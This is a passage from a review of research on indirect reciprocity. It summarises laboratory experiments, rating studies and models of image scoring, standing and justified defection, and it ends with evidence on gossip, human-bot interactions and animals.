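West and colleagues acknowledge that an act is hard to classify when it brings both kinds of benefit. Helping by the discriminators who start out among cousins is an example. Let M be a discriminator's chance of meeting another discriminator. By helping, it loses 1 in round one and M in round two, and it gains 5M through its good reputation, which adds up to 4M − 1. It also receives 0.625 more than a defector in round one because its relatives are more likely to be helpers.

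While discriminators are rare, M is 0.125 and the direct effect of helping is −0.5, so helping is altruistic and spreads through kin selection. Once discriminators exceed about 14 per cent of the population, M rises above 0.25 and the direct effect becomes positive, so players following the same rule now benefit themselves by helping.

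## Experiments and field studies with people

In these theories, discriminators check a stranger's record before they help, and observers excuse people who refuse to help someone with a bad reputation. Researchers have tested both assumptions in laboratory games since 2000, mostly with students who played for small sums. The games show which strategies people use, but they don't measure evolutionary stability, because a session lasts an hour or two and strategies don't spread or die out according to what they earn.

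### Helping those who have helped

Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, ran the first experiment on indirect reciprocity in humans. Eighty Swiss students played in eight groups of ten under pseudonyms, knowing that nobody could repay a donor directly. Each student acted once as donor and once as recipient in each of six rounds. Donors saw all of the recipient's earlier choices and could give up 2 Swiss francs so that the recipient got 4. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had higher image scores on average than those who got none. According to Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, the students who rarely gave money gave it only to people with very high scores.

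Donors therefore do use records, but a donor who helps someone generous may want to reward that person or to improve their own record. In 2009 Engelmann and Fischbacher, in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, separated the two motives by hiding half of the records. Eighty students in Zurich played in five sessions of 16 people and 80 rounds each. Pairs and donors were chosen at random. Helping cost the donor 6 points and gave the recipient 15, with each point worth 0.1 Swiss francs. A record listed the player's last five decisions as donor. Donors could see it during one half of the session but not the other, and all players knew which half was which.

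| | Recipient's record visible | Recipient's record hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's record visible | 74% helped | 69% helped |
| Donor's record hidden | 37% helped | 32% helped |

Donors helped about twice as often when helping could benefit them later. In all five sessions, even donors with hidden records helped more often when the recipient had a good record. Some people thus reward helpers without any prospect of a return, although a few donors may have acted out of habit or to impress the experimenter.

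Engelmann and Fischbacher also calculated what a player would earn by keeping a given visible record. The next table shows the chances of receiving help that follow from those earnings and the cost of helping.

| Times helped in last five turns | Chance of receiving help | Earnings per round, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.57 |
| 2 | 30% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 43% | 1.39 |
| 4 | 64% | 2.42 |
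| 5 | 66% | 1.92 |

A perfect record cost 0.6 points more per round than a record with one refusal, but brought hardly any more help. The most common record was four out of five when records were visible and zero when they were hidden. Donors' tolerance of a single refusal resembles that of the residents in Berger and Grüne's model.

A quarter of the players helped only while their record was visible, and 12 of these 20 did not clearly respond to the recipient's record. These 12 closely resemble the mutant Leimar and Hammerstein used to criticize image scoring, a player who cares only about their own score. Players who helped at least twice as often when their record was visible, and who did not reward good records, earned 1.23 times their session's average, while those who rewarded good records and cared little about visibility earned 0.69 times the average.

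Engelmann and Fischbacher conclude that strategists would drive out the players who help even when their record is hidden, and so undermine cooperation. The existence of strategists is a real problem for the 1998 model. The size of their advantage is less informative, because it depends partly on the design. Players who helped while their record was hidden were bound to lose by it, and that loss would disappear in a community where all records are visible. The strategists' advantage would also shrink as they spread, since a good record is worthless once nobody rewards it.

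Ule, Schram and colleagues (2009) found in *Indirect Punishment and Generosity Toward Strangers* that generosity towards strangers benefits the giver only if people can punish unhelpful strangers. This fits the models in which costly punishment raises the value of a good reputation.

### A player who always refuses

The first experiments didn't show whether people judged others by image scoring or by standing, so Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, secretly instructed one player in each of 23 groups of seven to always refuse to help. Image scorers and people who judge by standing would both refuse to help this player, but only image scorers would then think worse of a donor who refused.

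Over 16 rounds, when donors refused the planted player, other players refused them in turn almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. The donors seem to have expected this, since they made up for refusing the planted player by giving more to everyone else. If the others had used standing, this extra giving would have been a waste of money.

Milinski and colleagues suggested that standing may demand too much memory, much as Nowak and Sigmund had feared. An image score of +15, by contrast, is still good even if an observer missed a few actions. In this experiment, however, observers could easily see that these refusals were justified because the planted player had refused everyone, which makes the result stronger evidence against standing in this setting.

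Twelve of the groups saw the recipients' earlier dealings in more detail than the other eleven, but this made no obvious difference. The comparison is weak because all players had watched every interaction anyway.

### Asking why someone refused

Later experiments let donors choose how much to find out about recipients. In *Reputation-based cooperation*, Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016) had 160 people play 100 rounds in groups of ten. Helping cost 200 points and gave the recipient 250, and 300 points were worth one euro. Donors saw the recipient's last three decisions. In six groups, they could also look up, for free, the information the recipient had when making one of these decisions. In another six groups this cost 5 points, and in the remaining four they could not look it up.

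Donors asked mostly about refusals, which were the subject of 62.5 per cent of requests when information was free and 87.5 per cent when it wasn't. They also asked most often about recipients with mixed records, where the answer was most likely to matter.

The answers had a large effect. By the study's estimates, the odds of receiving help were about 16 times lower for someone who had refused a person with a perfect record than for someone who had refused a person who never helped. That difference would reduce an 80 per cent chance of help to 20 per cent. Many participants still used only the recipient's own record. Donors helped in 60 per cent of meetings with free information, 51 per cent with costly information and 48 per cent without any, but these differences were not statistically significant.

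The experiment shows that some people excuse justified defection, and that a few will pay to find out whether a defection was justified. It provides less evidence about the problem of evaders, because these donors bought information for their own use instead of producing it for everyone.

In *Experimental evidence of selective inattention in reputation-based cooperation* (2018), Okada, Yamamoto and colleagues let each of 152 players uncover up to four of ten facts about a recipient. Five facts showed whether the recipient had helped in each of the last five rounds, and the other five showed how helpful the person they could have helped had been each time. Helping cost 100 and gave the recipient 300. Players most often chose two facts of each kind.

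Players usually helped recipients who had helped someone, whoever that person was. If the recipient had refused to help, players also considered whether the person refused had been helpful. If players first learned that the recipient had dealt with someone unhelpful, whether the recipient had helped that person had no detectable effect on their decision. This result resembles staying, the norm under which dealings with bad people leave a reputation unchanged. But the result rests on only 254 decisions, so the effect may have been too small to detect.

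*Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, by Tateishi and Imada (2026), reviews the mixed evidence from other games. In a 2005 experiment by Gary Bolton, Elena Katok and Axel Ockenfels, donors helped most when they knew both what the recipient had done and what the recipient's previous partner had done. But in the experiment of Ule and colleagues, about twice as many conditional helpers used only the recipient's record as used both kinds of information.

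### How people rate a refusal

Another way to find out which norm people hold is to describe a donor and ask what they think of them. Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020), in *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, did this with three separate samples of 200 people in Japan. One story was about a restaurant worker whom a colleague asks to take over a night shift, one about a neighbour who wants personal advice, and one about a giving game. The person asking was either well liked or known to be selfish. Participants rated the donor on three five-point scales, so totals ran from 3 to 15, with 9 as the midpoint. The medians were:

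| What the donor did | Night shift | Advice | Giving game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Helped a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refused a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Refused a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Ratings of donors who refused to help a bad recipient formed a single cluster in the middle, neither praising nor condemning them. If some participants had used image scoring and others standing, there would have been two clusters, one low and one high. The neutral ratings agree with laboratory findings that Milinski reviews, in which people improved their reputation by rewarding others but not by punishing them, even when the punishment was justified.

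A middling rating could mean that the donor becomes neutral or that the donor's reputation stays the same. The difference matters because the leading eight require a good donor to stay good after refusing a bad recipient. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025) therefore also varied the donor's earlier reputation in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*. They collected 1,850 responses to 18 versions of the night-shift story, in which the donor and the recipient were each good, bad or unknown.

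Helping raised the donor's reputation by one step, from bad to neutral or from neutral to good. Refusing lowered it by one step, except that refusing a bad recipient left it unchanged. That exception is consistent with the leading eight, in particular with L1, the standing norm, but the one-step changes are not, because under the leading eight a bad donor becomes good again after helping once.

Yamamoto and colleagues then asked which action rules would evolve if everyone judged in this way, with public reputations and no assessment errors. When players also made no execution errors, the only evolutionarily stable rule was to help only neutral people. Under this rule, a good player gains by refusing to help, because that returns them to neutral, and people help in only a third of meetings. In simulations with b = 3, c = 1 and a constant supply of mutants, the outcome depended on the rates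 of execution error and mutation. When both were 2 per cent, players who refused only bad recipients took over and nearly everyone helped. When errors rose to 5 per cent and mutations fell to 1 per cent, players who helped only neutral people took over instead. The norm that people describe can thus sustain cooperation, but it does not meet the strict definition of stability that the leading eight satisfy.

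Tateishi and Imada tested whether people judge members of their own group more carefully. They planned the experiment and its main hypothesis in advance, recruited 604 people in Japan, and grouped them by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. Each participant rated 16 donors in a giving game on a scale from 0 to 100. Donors who refused to help a good recipient scored 16 points lower than those who refused to help a bad one. Donors who helped a good recipient scored 4 points higher than those who helped a bad one. This gap between helping good and bad recipients was about 6 points larger when donor and recipient both belonged to the participant's group than when neither did.

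Participants said they were more willing to give money to a donor who had refused a good recipient than to one who had refused a bad recipient, even though they rated the first donor worse. This result is hard to explain. Tateishi and Imada suggest that the good recipients, who had given five times out of five, may have seemed excessively generous, which some Japanese participants in earlier research disliked. That would explain sympathy for donors who refused them, but not why the same participants rated those donors worse. No money depended on these answers, so they are weaker evidence than the choices in Swakman and colleagues' game. Still, a model that derives help directly from reputation would not capture this difference between ratings and willingness to give.

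### A theory in which strategies coexist

People behaved differently from one another in all of these experiments, while most models give everybody the same norm. Gaudeul, Keser and Müller (2019), in *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity*, built a theory without shared judgments of good and bad. A donor sees whether the recipient helped last time and whether the person the recipient faced had helped the time before. These two facts make four possible cases, and a strategy says whether to help in each, so there are 16 strategies.

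Donors fail to help with a small probability, and misread a recipient's record with the same probability. If these errors are rare, universal defection is stable at any cost, and there is one other stable outcome for each range of c/b up to one half:

- If c/b is below 0.2, unconditional cooperators coexist with players who refuse only those who refused a helper. These can be called fair refusers.
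- If c/b is between 0.2 and 0.5, two more types join them. One refuses anyone who refused last time, as under image scoring. The other refuses only those who refused a refuser.

The first mixture is stable because recipients' past actions are sometimes misread. When errors are rare, a share 1/(4 + x) of the recipients who seem to have refused a helper did not, where x is the share of fair refusers. A donor who refuses one of these recipients has then refused a helper, and loses b if the next donor is a fair refuser. Refusing recipients who seem to have refused a helper therefore saves c and loses bx/(4 + x) on average. With b = 10 and c = 1, the two are equal when x is 44 per cent. If x falls below that, the average loss is smaller, so fair refusers do better than unconditional cooperators and their share recovers. As c/b rises to 0.2, the stable value of x rises to 100 per cent, and the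 other two types are then needed to keep defectors out.

Neither strategy in this mixture is an ESS, since both earn the same. The mixture as a whole is stable under the replicator equation.

The experiment had 168 participants in 14 groups of 12, who played 11 rounds and never met the same person twice. Each unit was worth 10 euro cents. The benefit was 25 units, and the cost was 5 units in half of the groups and 10 in the others. In rounds 5 and 11, participants stated what they would do in each of the four cases. The table shows how many chose each strategy in round 11, out of 84 participants at each cost.

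| Strategy | Cost 5 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | 23 | 25 |
| Refuse only those who refused a helper | 11 | 5 |
| Refuse only those who refused a refuser | 13 | 6 |
| Refuse anyone who refused | 21 | 25 |
| Never help | 6 | 12 |
| Any of the other 11 | 10 | 11 |

Across both rounds and both costs, participants chose one of the four predicted strategies 79 per cent of the time, falling to 73 per cent in round 11 at the higher cost. Gaudeul and colleagues regard this as strong support for indirect reciprocity. But the four strategies are all those that help anyone who helped last time, so the result mainly confirms that people help those who help others, as Wedekind and Milinski had already found.

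The theory's more specific predictions did much worse. Gaudeul and colleagues estimated that participants made errors in 7.5 per cent of decisions. With that error rate and the lower cost, their formulas imply that 85 to 91 per cent of players should be fair refusers, but only 13 per cent were. Participants at that cost would have helped 43 per cent of the time when the recipient had refused a helper and 42 per cent when the recipient had refused a refuser, so on the whole they did not excuse justified defection. One possible reason for the contrast with Swakman and colleagues' donors is that these participants learned only one past action of the person refused, which is weak evidence that the person deserved refusal.

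At the higher cost, the formulas allow a wide range of mixtures, but cooperation is stable only if the error rate stays below about 7.7 per cent, which is barely above the estimated rate.

Raising the cost should also have made fair refusers rarer and the other three types more common. Fair refusers did become rarer, but so did those who refused only people who had refused a refuser. The other two types gained two and four people, respectively, too few to mean much.

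Gaudeul and colleagues could not explain why some players, most of whom made the same choice in both rounds, never helped. A rough calculation from the other participants' answers suggests that never helping was more profitable when helping cost 10 units, which may explain their choice. At that cost, helping a helper raised a player's chance of receiving help in the next round from 44 to 77 per cent, which was worth about 8 units. When helping cost 5 units, it brought about 12, and half as many people never helped.

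### Public contributions, gossip and bots

Reputation can also support contributions that benefit a whole group. Milinski describes an experiment in which groups of six alternated between a helping game and a public goods game. Players who had not contributed received less help in the next round, and contributions stayed high. After round 16, some groups learned that only public goods rounds would follow, and their contributions collapsed.

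In a follow-up by Dirk Semmann and others, 20 groups of six played the public goods game under two names, only one of which they also used in the helping game. People contributed far more under that name. Both results agree with Engelmann and Fischbacher's finding that much generosity is an investment in reputation. They also show that a reputation earned in one kind of interaction is useful in another, whereas most models track conduct in a single game.

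Field evidence is more limited. Engelmann and Fischbacher cite Harbaugh's 1998 data, which suggest that people give to charity partly for prestige, and note that charities commonly publish donors' names and donation amounts. In a laboratory study they also cite, participants who could contribute to an anonymous fund or a publicized one overwhelmingly chose the publicized one. This shows that people want others to see their generosity, but not that others then treat them better. In another experiment, however, players did reward those who had donated to UNICEF.

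A historical case comes closer to the norms in the theory. In the eleventh century, a group of Mediterranean traders relied on one another as agents overseas. Gaudeul and colleagues quote the economic historian Avner Greif's account of their rules. No member would employ an agent who had cheated another member, and an agent who cheated someone who had done so was not considered a cheat. These rules allowed justified defection, and the merchants had much more at stake than students do. The account doesn't establish how much of the traders' honesty was due to the rules.

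Gossip can give donors some of the information they lack. In experiments that Milinski reviews, several pieces of gossip about a person conveyed that person's reputation fairly reliably, and people used the gossip to decide whom to trust with money.

Whether people help can depend on who the recipient is as well as on what the recipient has done. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, ran two experiments in which people interacted with computer-controlled players (bots) and with humans. Reputation encouraged generosity much less when people knew that bots were present, apparently because they didn't think bots deserved help as humans do. In the models, by contrast, a recipient needs only a good reputation to get help.

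### Other animals

Evidence from animals is sparse and indirect. Milinski mentions song sparrows, which distrust neighbours they have overheard behaving aggressively towards other birds, and cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger client fish while other clients watch. Redouan Bshary suggested that cleaners may adjust their behaviour to influence these onlookers, even deceiving them when that benefits the cleaners. In both cases an animal's conduct towards one individual affects how others respond to it, which indirect reciprocity requires. But a sparrow that avoids a dangerous neighbour protects itself immediately, and a client that chooses a good cleaner gets better service. Neither gives up anything to reward an animal for helping a third party.
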